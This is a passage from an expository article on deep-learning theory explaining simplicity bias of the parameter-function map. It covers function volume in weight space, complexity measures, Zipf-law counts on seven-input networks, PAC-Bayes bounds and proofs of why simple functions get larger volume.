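# Simplicity bias of the parameter-function map in overparameterized neural networks

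## What it means for a function to occupy volume in weight space

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the output a label such as "ship"; the weights determine which label each photograph gets. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of labeled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. A network generalizes if it also gives the right answers on examples outside the training set.

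Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, which makes them overparameterized. By the older standards of statistics, a model with this much freedom should generalize poorly, because it can fit noise as easily as signal. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used no explicit regularization, meaning penalties and other devices that discourage a model from fitting noise. The network fit every training label and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they retrained the same network on random labels, it again fit every training label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

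They also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their classifier had. The classifier therefore has more than enough weights for there to be settings that get all 50,000 true labels right and give arbitrary answers on everything else. Training does not end up at those settings, and low training error cannot be the reason, because the training error is zero there too.

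Classical learning theory guarantees good generalization by limiting how rich a class of functions the learner can choose from. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that for overparameterized networks, the class is so rich that the guarantees become vacuous. Something else must determine which function the network learns among those that fit the training data. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the prevailing view is that networks generalize because of a bias that SGD itself introduces. The rival view is that the weight settings that generalize occupy more volume than the others that fit, so almost any method of finding a fit would tend to find one that generalizes. To make this view precise, one has to say what occupies the volume and how to measure it.

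### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the parameter-function map, which takes each full setting of the weights, θ, to the input-output function that the network computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function.

A "function" here is a list of outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If the inputs are n binary digits, the list can cover all 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a yes-or-no function is a string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones (128 of them in the seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled). There are too many possible images to list, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a function as the labels a network gives to the images in one particular training set and test set. Two networks that agree on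 those images count as the same function, even if they differ on others.

Now draw the weights at random from some stated distribution p(θ). The probability that the network computes f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where M is the parameter-function map and the bracket equals 1 when the setting θ gives f and 0 when it does not. The integral adds up the probability of all the settings that produce f. This is the volume of f, and the whole collection of these probabilities is the prior over functions. For a small network one can estimate it by drawing weights many times and counting.

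Volume has to be measured as a probability because raw size is often useless. If doubling every weight leaves the function unchanged, as in the example below, each function's region extends to infinity, and infinite regions are hard to compare. P(f) therefore depends on both the architecture and the distribution over weights. Mingard and colleagues report that for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, reasonable choices of distribution change P(f) little. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces the general idea to earlier work on Bayesian neural networks and infinitely wide networks.

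### A unit with two inputs

The smallest interesting case, a single threshold unit with two inputs, can be worked out by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term (a constant added to the sum). The weights w1 and w2 are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero. Because the distribution is continuous, the probability that the sum is exactly zero is zero unless both inputs are 0.

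On the input (0,0) the sum is always zero, so the output is always 0, which rules out half of the sixteen possible functions. The signs of the weights determine most of the other outputs, and each of the four sign combinations has probability 1/4. If both weights are negative, no input gives a positive sum and the unit computes the constant 0. If both are positive, every input except (0,0) gives 1, which is OR. If w1 is positive and w2 negative, the unit outputs 1 on (1,0) and 0 on (0,1), and its output on (1,1) depends on which weight is larger in absolute value. Both orderings are equally likely, so each of the two resulting functions has probability 1/8. The case where w1 is negative and w2 positive splits in the same way, with the inputs exchanged.

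| Function | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that produce it | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0000 | both negative | 1/4 |
| OR | 0111 | both positive | 1/4 |
| x1 | 0011 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 1/8 |
| x1 and not x2 | 0010 | w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 1/8 |
| x2 | 0101 | w2 positive, w1 negative, w2 larger in size | 1/8 |
| x2 and not x1 | 0100 | w2 positive, w1 negative, w1 larger in size | 1/8 |
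| AND | 0001 | none | 0 |
| XOR | 0110 | none | 0 |

No choice of weights produces AND, which would require two non-positive weights with a positive sum, or XOR, which would require two positive weights with a non-positive sum. The remaining six functions occupy wedges of the (w1, w2) plane that meet at the origin, two of 90 degrees and four of 45.

The table agrees with a general theorem. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that for such a unit with n inputs, the number of input vectors that give output 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Here the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4. The constant 0 is the only function with count 0, so it has the full 1/4, while the 1/4 for count 2 is divided between x1 and x2.

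This example shows that functions can occupy unequal shares of the volume, but it is weak evidence of simplicity bias. OR has twice the volume of x1, although x1 is the shorter formula, and AND has no volume, although it is about as simple as a function gets. With two inputs, there are too few functions for "simple" and "complex" to mean much.

### Short and long descriptions

With four inputs a function is a string of sixteen digits. Compare

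0101010101010101

0110001011110100

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The program "print 01 eight times" produces a regular sixteen-digit string, but an irregular string of the same length may have no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full. At sixteen digits, the saving is barely larger than the overhead of the programming language. At sixteen million digits, the repeating pattern would still take one line, while a typical irregular string would take about sixteen million digits. No procedure can find the shortest program for every string, so experiments need a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

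The usual measure is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. To compute it, we read the string from left to right and cut it into words, ending each word as soon as it no longer matches any run of digits that starts earlier in the string. The first string becomes 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, which is three words because everything after the second digit copies what came before. The second becomes 0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 1010 | 0, which is seven. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the counts for the string read forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of its length. (Strings of all zeros or all ones get just the logarithm.) The first string scores 12, and the second, which has six words when read backwards, scores 26. Both contain eight ones, so a measure that depends only on the proportion of ones, such as entropy, gives them the same score.

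Lempel-Ziv complexity misses some regularities, such as those in the digits of π, which it rates as random even though a short program can print them. It also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. In numerical order, the function "copy the last input" gives the first string above, but if the same sixteen inputs are listed in a suitably scrambled order, the same function gives the second string. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and argue that the effect is negligible for orderings that are themselves simple. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not resolve the deeper objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues that description length always depends on an encoding, so a function with a short description under one encoding can have a long one under another.

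With these measures in hand, simplicity bias is the tendency of P(f) to be much larger for functions with short descriptions.

### What happens when the network must fit the data

So far there has been no training set. Let S be one, and suppose that we accept only networks that get every example in it right. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each function after seeing S:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

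For exact fitting, P(S|f) is 1 if f agrees with every example in S and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that agree with every example. A function that fits therefore has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), and every other function has posterior probability zero. Because P(S) is the same for all the functions that fit, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If f has a thousand times the prior volume of g and both fit, f also has a thousand times the posterior probability of g.

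Suppose the two-input unit has one training example, that (1,0) should give 1. The only functions that fit this example are OR, x1 and "x1 and not x2", with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1/2, so the posteriors are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Drawing random weights until a draw fits the example would give the same distribution, and would take two draws on average.

The posterior also gives predictions for inputs outside the training set. On (1,1), OR and x1 output 1 and "x1 and not x2" outputs 0, so a randomly drawn network that fits the training data will output 1 with probability 3/4, compared with 2/3 if the three functions were equally likely. The prior therefore improves the prediction on this input if the correct output is 1 and worsens it if the true rule is "x1 and not x2".

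In large networks too, a prior that favors simple functions helps when the target is simple in the same sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues think most real-world targets are, because real data has so much structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is a substantive assumption about the learning problem. Classical theory connects good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, but the group knows of no theorem that connects it in the same way to the simplicity of an individual function, so calling the preference "Occam's razor" does not by itself justify it.

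### Three different claims

People who discuss simplicity bias often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim, about P(f) before any training, is that random networks are simple. Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random draw may still be unlikely to be simple, because there are so many more complex functions. If P(f) halved with every extra bit of description while the number of functions doubled, every level of complexity would get the same total probability. How simple a typical random network is depends on how fast P(f) falls compared with how fast the number of functions grows.

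Another is that trained networks resemble random networks that happen to fit the data. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends on f. The claim is that P_SGD(f|S) is close to the posterior P_B(f|S). This does not follow from Bayes' rule, and it can fail even for the two-input unit. Suppose we train the unit on the same single example with the perceptron rule, which adds a small amount to each weight whose input is 1 when the output is 0 and should be 1. Half of all random starts already fit, and these are distributed as in the posterior. In the other half, w1 starts out negative, and the rule raises it until it is just above zero, leaving w2 unchanged. If w2 is positive, the result is OR. If w2 is negative, it almost always outweighs the tiny w1, and the result is "x1 and not x2". For very small steps, OR ends up with probability 1/2, as in the posterior,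 but "x1 and not x2" has 3/8 and x1 has 1/8, although each has 1/4 in the posterior because their volumes are equal. How far SGD shifts probability in this way in real networks is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

The definitions above give the least direct support to the remaining claim, that simple functions are computed by general procedures. P(f) includes every weight setting that produces the right list of outputs, however the network computes them. Suppose two networks steer through mazes, one by storing the correct move for each maze on a list and the other by working out a route. If they make the same moves on that list, they compute the same function by this definition, and P(f) does not show which kind of network fills more of the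 volume. A longer list of mazes might separate them, but it would still be unclear whether the route-finder is simple in the sense associated with larger volume in weight space. A short description of it in English or a programming language does not settle that question.

Search here means a procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against an objective and returns a good one. Part of its appeal is that a short search routine can replace a long table of stored answers. In overparameterized networks without regularization, does volume alone favor search over stored answers or a collection of heuristics?

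## Random networks on seven Boolean inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied functions of seven inputs, each 0 or 1. They chose this size because the two-input unit has too few functions to test simplicity bias, while a network that classifies photographs has far too many to count. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, gives the example of a doctor who asks seven yes-or-no questions, on topics such as fever, cough and diabetes, and then decides whether to send the patient to hospital. There are 128 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Knowing the right decision for half of the cases still leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that agree with all of those decisions.

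The network has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output, for a total of 2,001 parameters, including biases. The group checked that it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so a shortage of parameters would not explain a scarcity of complex functions among random draws.

### Counting and ranking

To estimate P(f), the group drew all the weights 10¹⁰ times from one distribution and 10⁷ times from each of several others, both Gaussian and uniform, with different variances. They counted how often each string of 128 outputs came up.

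If all functions were equally likely, the chance that even two of 10¹⁰ draws gave the same function would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the group sorted the functions by frequency and plotted frequency against rank, the points lay close to Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word counts, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (128 ln 2 × r)

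Here r is the rank, and 128 ln 2, about 88.7, is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is close to ln N. The top function gets 1/88.7 of the volume, about 1.1%, and the millionth gets about one part in 10⁸. In 10¹⁰ draws, we would expect the top function about 110 million times and the millionth about 110 times. If all functions had equal volume, each would get about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of the total.

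The choice of weight distribution had very little effect on the curve. However, Louis reports that in networks of tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the curve changes as the weights get larger. The formula contains the number of functions but not the number of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that once a network is large enough to express every function, adding more weights should not change P(f) much. If so, the bias would persist however overparameterized the network became.

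### How far the measurements reach

The group estimates that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but about thirty of these are extrapolated. The estimate extends Zipf's law to the last of the 2¹²⁸ functions, which would have 1/2¹²⁸ of the volume of the first. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws cannot show a frequency below 10⁻¹⁰, so the measured range covers eight orders of magnitude, from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰. The lower end of this range is unreliable, because a function that appears once in the sample may have a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰.

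The main argument for the extrapolation is that the fit has no adjustable parameters. This is some evidence, because the height of the curve depends on where the law ends. If the law held only for the first 10²⁰ functions and the rest had negligible volume, every measured frequency would be about twice as high. But a factor of two is small on a plot that covers eight orders of magnitude, so the match only loosely constrains the far end of the curve.

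Under this law, every tenfold increase in rank adds about 2.6 percentage points to the cumulative probability. The hundred million most common functions, roughly those frequent enough to measure with 10¹⁰ draws, would together have only about a fifth of the total probability. If the law holds across all ranks, most random draws would therefore land on functions too rare to measure, even though the most common function is 10³⁸ times as likely as the rarest.

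### Are the common functions simple?

To see which kinds of functions were most frequent, the group plotted each function's frequency in a sample of 10⁸ draws against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. On this scale, a constant function scores 7 and the function "copy the last input" scores 21. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

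Random networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers differed somewhat in the complexity of the functions they produced. High-complexity functions became more common as the number of hidden layers rose from zero to two, probably because the networks could express more functions. Beyond two layers, the distribution shifted back toward simpler functions.

Lempel-Ziv complexity, with its blind spots and its dependence on the order of the inputs, is a crude measure, so the group repeated the plot with four others:

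- entropy;
- Boolean complexity, the number of operations in a logical formula for the function after a standard algorithm has shortened it;
- generalization complexity, which measures how often the output changes when one or two input digits change;
- the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs for which changing a single digit can change the output.

All four measures gave similar results, with the most probable functions being simple. This largely answers the worry about ordering, because none of these measures depends on the order of the list. It does not show which kind of simplicity the network favors, since the measures can disagree. For example, the parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. A very short program computes it, and its string repeats a few blocks, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is well below that of a random string. But changing any single input changes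 the output, so its critical sample ratio is the highest possible. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real-world functions.

They did find that entropy, which depends only on the proportion of ones, does not fully explain the network's bias. In a separate experiment, they trained the network on target functions of varying complexity and tested it on unseen inputs. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit all the training examples, so they used a variant that more often picks examples the network has recently got wrong. The error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on truly random targets the network did no better than guessing. They then trained a slightly smaller network only on targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros, which all have the same entropy. The error still varied considerably and rose with both Lempel-Ziv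 and generalization complexity.

### An upper bound from information theory

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a reason to expect this pattern before they looked for it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived a general relation between the probability of an output and its complexity:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

The relation concerns any rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a neural network, the input is a setting of the weights, and the output x is the whole function the network computes, written here as a string of 128 digits. K(x) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of x, using a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on x.

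If we feed random binary digits to a general-purpose computer, the chance of hitting the shortest program that outputs x is 2^(−K), where K is the program's length in digits. The probability of producing x is therefore at least 2^(−K), and Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that it is not much larger. A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and only one of these two bounds carries over to it.

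Given the map and the size of its input space, a short program can run through every input and tabulate the probability of each output. A standard code then gives an output x with probability P(x) a code word of about 1 + log₂(1/P(x)) binary digits, so likely outputs get shorter code words. An output with probability 1/1024, for example, gets 11 digits. The code word and the program together completely describe x, so the length of its shortest description, K(x), is at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant). A likely output therefore cannot be complex. The constants a and b allow for the approximation to K and for peculiarities of the map. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by requiring the bound at the highest complexity to be about one over the number of outputs.

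The argument has five conditions:

- The map must be simple, meaning that its own description is much shorter than that of a typical output. Otherwise the details of the map could determine which outputs are common.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can get far more inputs than others.
- There must be many outputs, since the neglected constants matter in small systems.
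- The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps do not favor any output.
- The map must be well behaved. In particular, it should not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, whose simplicity Lempel-Ziv complexity misses.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The map can be described as "read the weights, put them into the architecture, and evaluate it on every input". The length of this description grows slowly with the number of input digits n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ digits to write down. They regard the last condition as the least understood, and support it with the empirical finding that no function in the sample had both high probability and high complexity.

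Simplicity bias can fail to appear when the map is not simple. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a vector of 32 binary digits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s and outputs a 1 wherever the result is not negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rare ones, because the 1,024 random entries of the matrix largely determined which outputs were common. Simplicity bias did appear when they used matrices in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, provided the top row was simple. The map resembles a layer of a neural network, but it does not contradict the seven-input result, because it applies fixed weights to random inputs, while the parameter-function map samples the weights and keeps the list of inputs fixed.

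The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a map is biased. A map that gave every function probability 2⁻¹²⁸ would also satisfy it. The evidence that the seven-input network is biased comes from the counting, and the bound adds only that the functions with high probability should be simple.

A simple function can also have a very low probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives an example for a single threshold unit with seven inputs. One function outputs 1 only on 1000000 and 0100000, and another only on 1000000 and 0111111. Their complexity is similar, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares ones with many other inputs, so the unit tends to give it the same output as those inputs, and few settings of the weights make it an exception.

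Many simple functions may have volumes far below the bound, but random draws seldom produce them. Dingle and colleagues show that such outputs come only from unusually regular inputs, which are rare. Up to a constant factor, the outputs that fall short of the bound by a factor of 2^Δ or more have a total probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1). For a shortfall of about a thousandfold (Δ = 10), that is 0.2%. They found roughly this behavior in the two-layer network from the 2018 experiment and in models of RNA folding and financial trading.

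### A convolutional network on photographs

To test whether the bias also exists in larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1,000 random images from CIFAR10 and a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They drew the weights 250 times, and each draw gave a yes-or-no label to every image. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, so no labeling is likely to come up often enough to estimate its frequency by counting.

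They used an approximation instead. As the layers of a network get wider, the outputs that random weights produce on any fixed set of images approach a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, whose correlations can be calculated from the architecture. The probability of a labeling is then the probability that every output has the sign matching its label. Real networks are not infinitely wide, so the group checked the approximation on a case small enough to count labelings directly. For ten images of handwritten digits and 10⁷ random draws of a two-layer network, the counted frequencies agreed closely with the Gaussian process probabilities.

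The probabilities of the 250 labelings varied over many orders of magnitude and correlated strongly with the critical sample ratio, which for images is the fraction that have a very similar image with a different label. Labelings with a lower ratio tended to be more probable.

This supports simplicity bias in a more realistic network, but less directly than the counting does. For 1,000 images, two methods of approximating the required probability gave logarithms that differed by up to about 10%, which is ten orders of magnitude for a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Errors this large do not hide a trend that covers a much wider range, but they make individual values unreliable. The map is also no longer simple in the sense the bound requires, because it includes the 1,000 images, which take far more digits to describe than 1,000 labels do. At most, the bound applies to the complexity of a labeling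 given the images.

### From volume to a guarantee

The group also made the link between volume and generalization quantitative, with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that limits the error on new examples by comparing what the learner believed before and after seeing the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training examples, and let P(U) be their total volume, written as P(S) in Bayes' rule above. A function that gets 10% of all examples wrong has a probability of 0.9^m of getting m random examples right, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for m = 1,000. Functions that fit the data but have an error of 10% or more therefore have a total volume of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, averaged over possible training sets. If P(U) is much larger than this, say 10⁻³⁰, these functions make up a tiny share of the fitting volume except in rare, misleading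 training sets, so most of that volume generalizes well.

The exact version follows from a theorem of Langford and Seeger. It limits the expected error ε of a function drawn from any distribution Q, in terms of how far Q is from a prior P chosen before seeing the data. The distance is the average, over functions drawn from Q, of ln(Q(f)/P(f)). If Q is the Bayesian posterior, Q(f) equals P(f)/P(U) for every function that fits, so the logarithm is always ln(1/P(U)), and so is its average. The training error is zero, which simplifies the other side of the inequality. The result is

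−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. If all labelings were equally probable, P(U) would be 2^(−m), and the formula would give an error of about one half, the same as guessing. Any better guarantee has to come from a prior that gives the true labels more than an equal share.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process to compute P(U) for 10,000 training images from each of three standard sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10. They grouped the ten classes into two, the first five and the last five. Then they trained real networks with SGD until the networks fit every training image, and compared the error on new images with the bound.

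| Images | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and for CIFAR10 they guarantee almost nothing, but they rank the three datasets in the right order. They also rose with the real error when the group replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. Working backwards from the 13.4% bound for MNIST gives a P(U) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, the average probability of a labeling of 10,000 images.

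Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks compare distributions over weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, argue that comparing distributions over functions can give much tighter bounds. Two distributions over weights may be far apart and still produce nearly the same functions, so the distance between them can overstate how much the network has learned.

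The weak point is the step from the posterior to training. The theorem covers a network drawn at random from the weights that fit the training data, but the networks in the table were trained with SGD. To connect them, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. They and others later tested this assumption directly. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version of the theorem that holds for all but a small share of the posterior, so SGD does not have to sample uniformly as long as it does not favor the functions for which the theorem fails.

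The assumption does not seem to be exact. The bound depends on the variance of the random weights, which the group had to choose. The variance they measured after training was ten times smaller than the values they had used, and using the measured values raised the bound above 50% even for correct labels. They suggest that SGD may favor better solutions than volume alone would predict.

Mislabeled examples can also steer training toward functions that generalize worse. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) discusses networks trained on the correct examples together with an "attack set" of deliberately mislabeled ones. The volume that fits the correct examples stays the same, so the bound does not change, but the error on new examples rises. This is because the attack set moves training into a part of the fitting region that a random draw would almost never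 reach.

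## Why simple functions get more volume: proofs and counterexamples

Neither the counts for seven-input networks nor the upper bound of Dingle and colleagues explains where the bias comes from.

The most general explanation so far is redundancy. Suppose a small network computes f. A larger network can compute f too, by copying the small one in a few of its units and switching the other units off. Once a unit is off, most of the weights attached to it can take any value. The number of weights that have to be right therefore depends largely on the small network, and f gets a large volume in the big one. A function that needs every unit has no such freedom. (Whether a small network amounts to a short program is a separate question.)

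The simplest case with a full proof is a single threshold unit. It has no spare units to switch off, and its simplicity bias comes from symmetry instead.

### A single threshold unit

Mingard and colleagues proved that, for a unit without a bias term, every possible number of 1-outputs, t, is equally likely. This holds for any weight distribution that doesn't change when the sign of any weight is flipped.

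The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. All 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that, for given sizes, each pattern leads to a different t. If we flip an input's digits wherever the weight is negative, the ones in the flipped input pick out a group of weights, and each input gives a different group. The unit outputs 1 exactly when the sizes in this group add up to more than the sizes of the negative weights, so t is the number of groups whose total exceeds that of the negative weights. No two groups have the same total (except with probability zero), so each possible set of negative weights ranks differently by total and gives a different t.

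In the two-input example, suppose w1 has size 2 and w2 has size 1. The four groups of weights have totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. If neither weight is negative, three groups have totals above 0, so the unit outputs 1 for three inputs and computes OR. If only w2 is negative, two groups have totals above 1, and the function is x1. If only w1 is negative, one group has a total above 2, and the function is "x2 and not x1". If both are negative, no group has a total above 3, and the output is always 0. Each case has probability 1/4, as in the table worked out by hand.

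Very few functions have a t (number of 1-outputs) close to 0, so each of them gets a large share. With seven inputs, the constant 0 function gets 1/128 of the volume, and the seven functions with a single 1-output that the unit can express share another 1/128. A random unit has between 47 and 81 ones only 27% of the time, while a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ does so more than 99% of the time.

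Functions with few ones also have short formulas, because a formula can simply list the inputs that give 1. Mingard and colleagues used this to bound formula length. With seven inputs, a random unit has at least a 10% chance of computing a function that needs fewer than 90 logical connectives. For a function picked uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸, the chance is about 2⁻³⁸. This proves the existence of a bias that the information-theoretic bound assumes.

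But the theorem only concerns the proportion of ones, and a function with 64 ones can be simple too. Among the functions with exactly 64 ones, the group found that the seven most probable were those that copy a single input. This further bias toward simple functions is weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones. Each function occupies a cone in weight space, bounded by linear conditions on the weights. The group conjectures that the bias arises because complex functions typically need more of these conditions, which would tend to make their cones thinner.

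The result also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the digits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every input has an opposite, and the unit gives opposite outputs for the two. Every function it computes then outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs, so the bias toward unequal proportions disappears. Adding layers of ReLU units restores it. The group proved that, in the limit of infinite width, each extra ReLU layer lowers the average entropy further (for networks without bias terms). In their experiments, the two constant functions, which ignore their input, ended up with nearly all the probability as more layers were added.

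### Deep networks are slow to change their answer

A function can also be called simple if many digits of an input must change before its output does. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied wide ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and an input of n digits, each −1 or 1. They proved that, for large n, the nearest input with a different output is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, which is about five flips for n = 1,000. Flipping digits at random until the output changes takes a number of flips proportional to n. In simulations this was about n/3, or 333 for n = 1,000. For a function picked uniformly from all functions, the nearest input with a different output is on average one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips.

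This happens because one flip barely changes the output. Before the threshold turns it into a yes or no, the output is a random number, which we can scale to have variance 1. Each flip changes that number by a random amount with variance at most about 4/n. If successive changes were independent, it would take at least about n/4 flips for their total variance to reach 1, and only then would the sign be likely to change.

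Parity is simple but sensitive to every bit flip, so its probability is exponentially small in n. De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks favor insensitive functions, which are simple, but not the many simple functions that are sensitive.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports a network with discrete weights whose architectures correspond one to one with logical formulas in a standard form, an "or" of "and" terms. The network's prior exponentially favors functions with short formulas. Parity on seven inputs needs 64 terms in this form, the most that any seven-input function can need.

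The proofs of De Palma and colleagues rely on the Gaussian process approximation, but simulations with two hidden layers agreed with the approximation for n of about 100 or more. The choice of ReLU units also matters, because with tanh units the distance to the nearest input with a different output grows with n in the same way but can shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

### Copying a small network

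Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use a toy example to isolate the effect of redundancy. Suppose programs are strings of exactly 1,000 binary digits, and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. Under a uniform draw, a program that takes 20 digits, marker included, has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, because the other 980 digits are filler and can take any value. A program that needs all 1,000 digits has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The effect disappears if one draws uniformly from a list of valid programs without filler, since each then appears once. So a uniform draw of parameters favors short descriptions only if the encoding allows them to be padded with filler.

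Zero weights in a neural network can have the same effect as the END marker, because they let other weights take any value without changing the function. Suppose a network with 100 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output computes f, and consider a larger network with the same inputs and output but 1,000 hidden units. Each weight takes one of Q = 16 equally likely values, including zero. We can copy the small network into the large one by giving five of the hidden units its 500 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, and setting the outgoing weights of the other 995 units to zero. Those 995 units then don't affect the output, so their 99,500 incoming weights can be anything. Only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights need particular values, so a randomly drawn network computes f with probability at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

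In general, with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units in the large network and d₁* in the small one, the probability is at least

p = Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁)

This is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁶ in the example, but what matters is how it compares with the volume of networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Buzaglo and colleagues compare the two by analyzing guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits all N training examples. Because f itself fits, the search seldom takes much more than 1/p draws. The network it returns is therefore one of roughly 1/p candidates, all drawn without looking at the data. As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a candidate with error at least ε fits all N examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The expected number of such candidates that fit is thus at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

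The exact theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

In the example, ln(1/p) is about 4,159, so 42,000 training examples are enough to get an error below 10% with 99% probability. The same kind of argument applied to all 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million examples. The small network only has to exist, and the network that guess and check returns can be very different from it.

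In deeper networks, the copied units must also receive no input from the spare units in the layer below, which fixes more weights. If each unit has its own scale factor, setting that factor to zero switches the unit off, so the number of parameters that must be fixed again grows only in proportion to the width.

It is unclear whether real tasks meet the main assumption, that some small network labels every example correctly. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the group calculated how small that network would have to be for the bound to match the classifier's actual error of about 30% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It could have about 241,000 weights, with an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18. A network that size can compute complicated functions, but nobody has found one that labels every example correctly, and the group notes that ordinary training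 might miss it even if it exists.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

With continuous weights, the copying argument fails at the first step, because a random weight has zero probability of exactly equaling either zero or its counterpart in the small network. Buzaglo and colleagues avoided this problem for two-layer networks by assuming that the training examples lie some distance from the small network's boundaries. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M.

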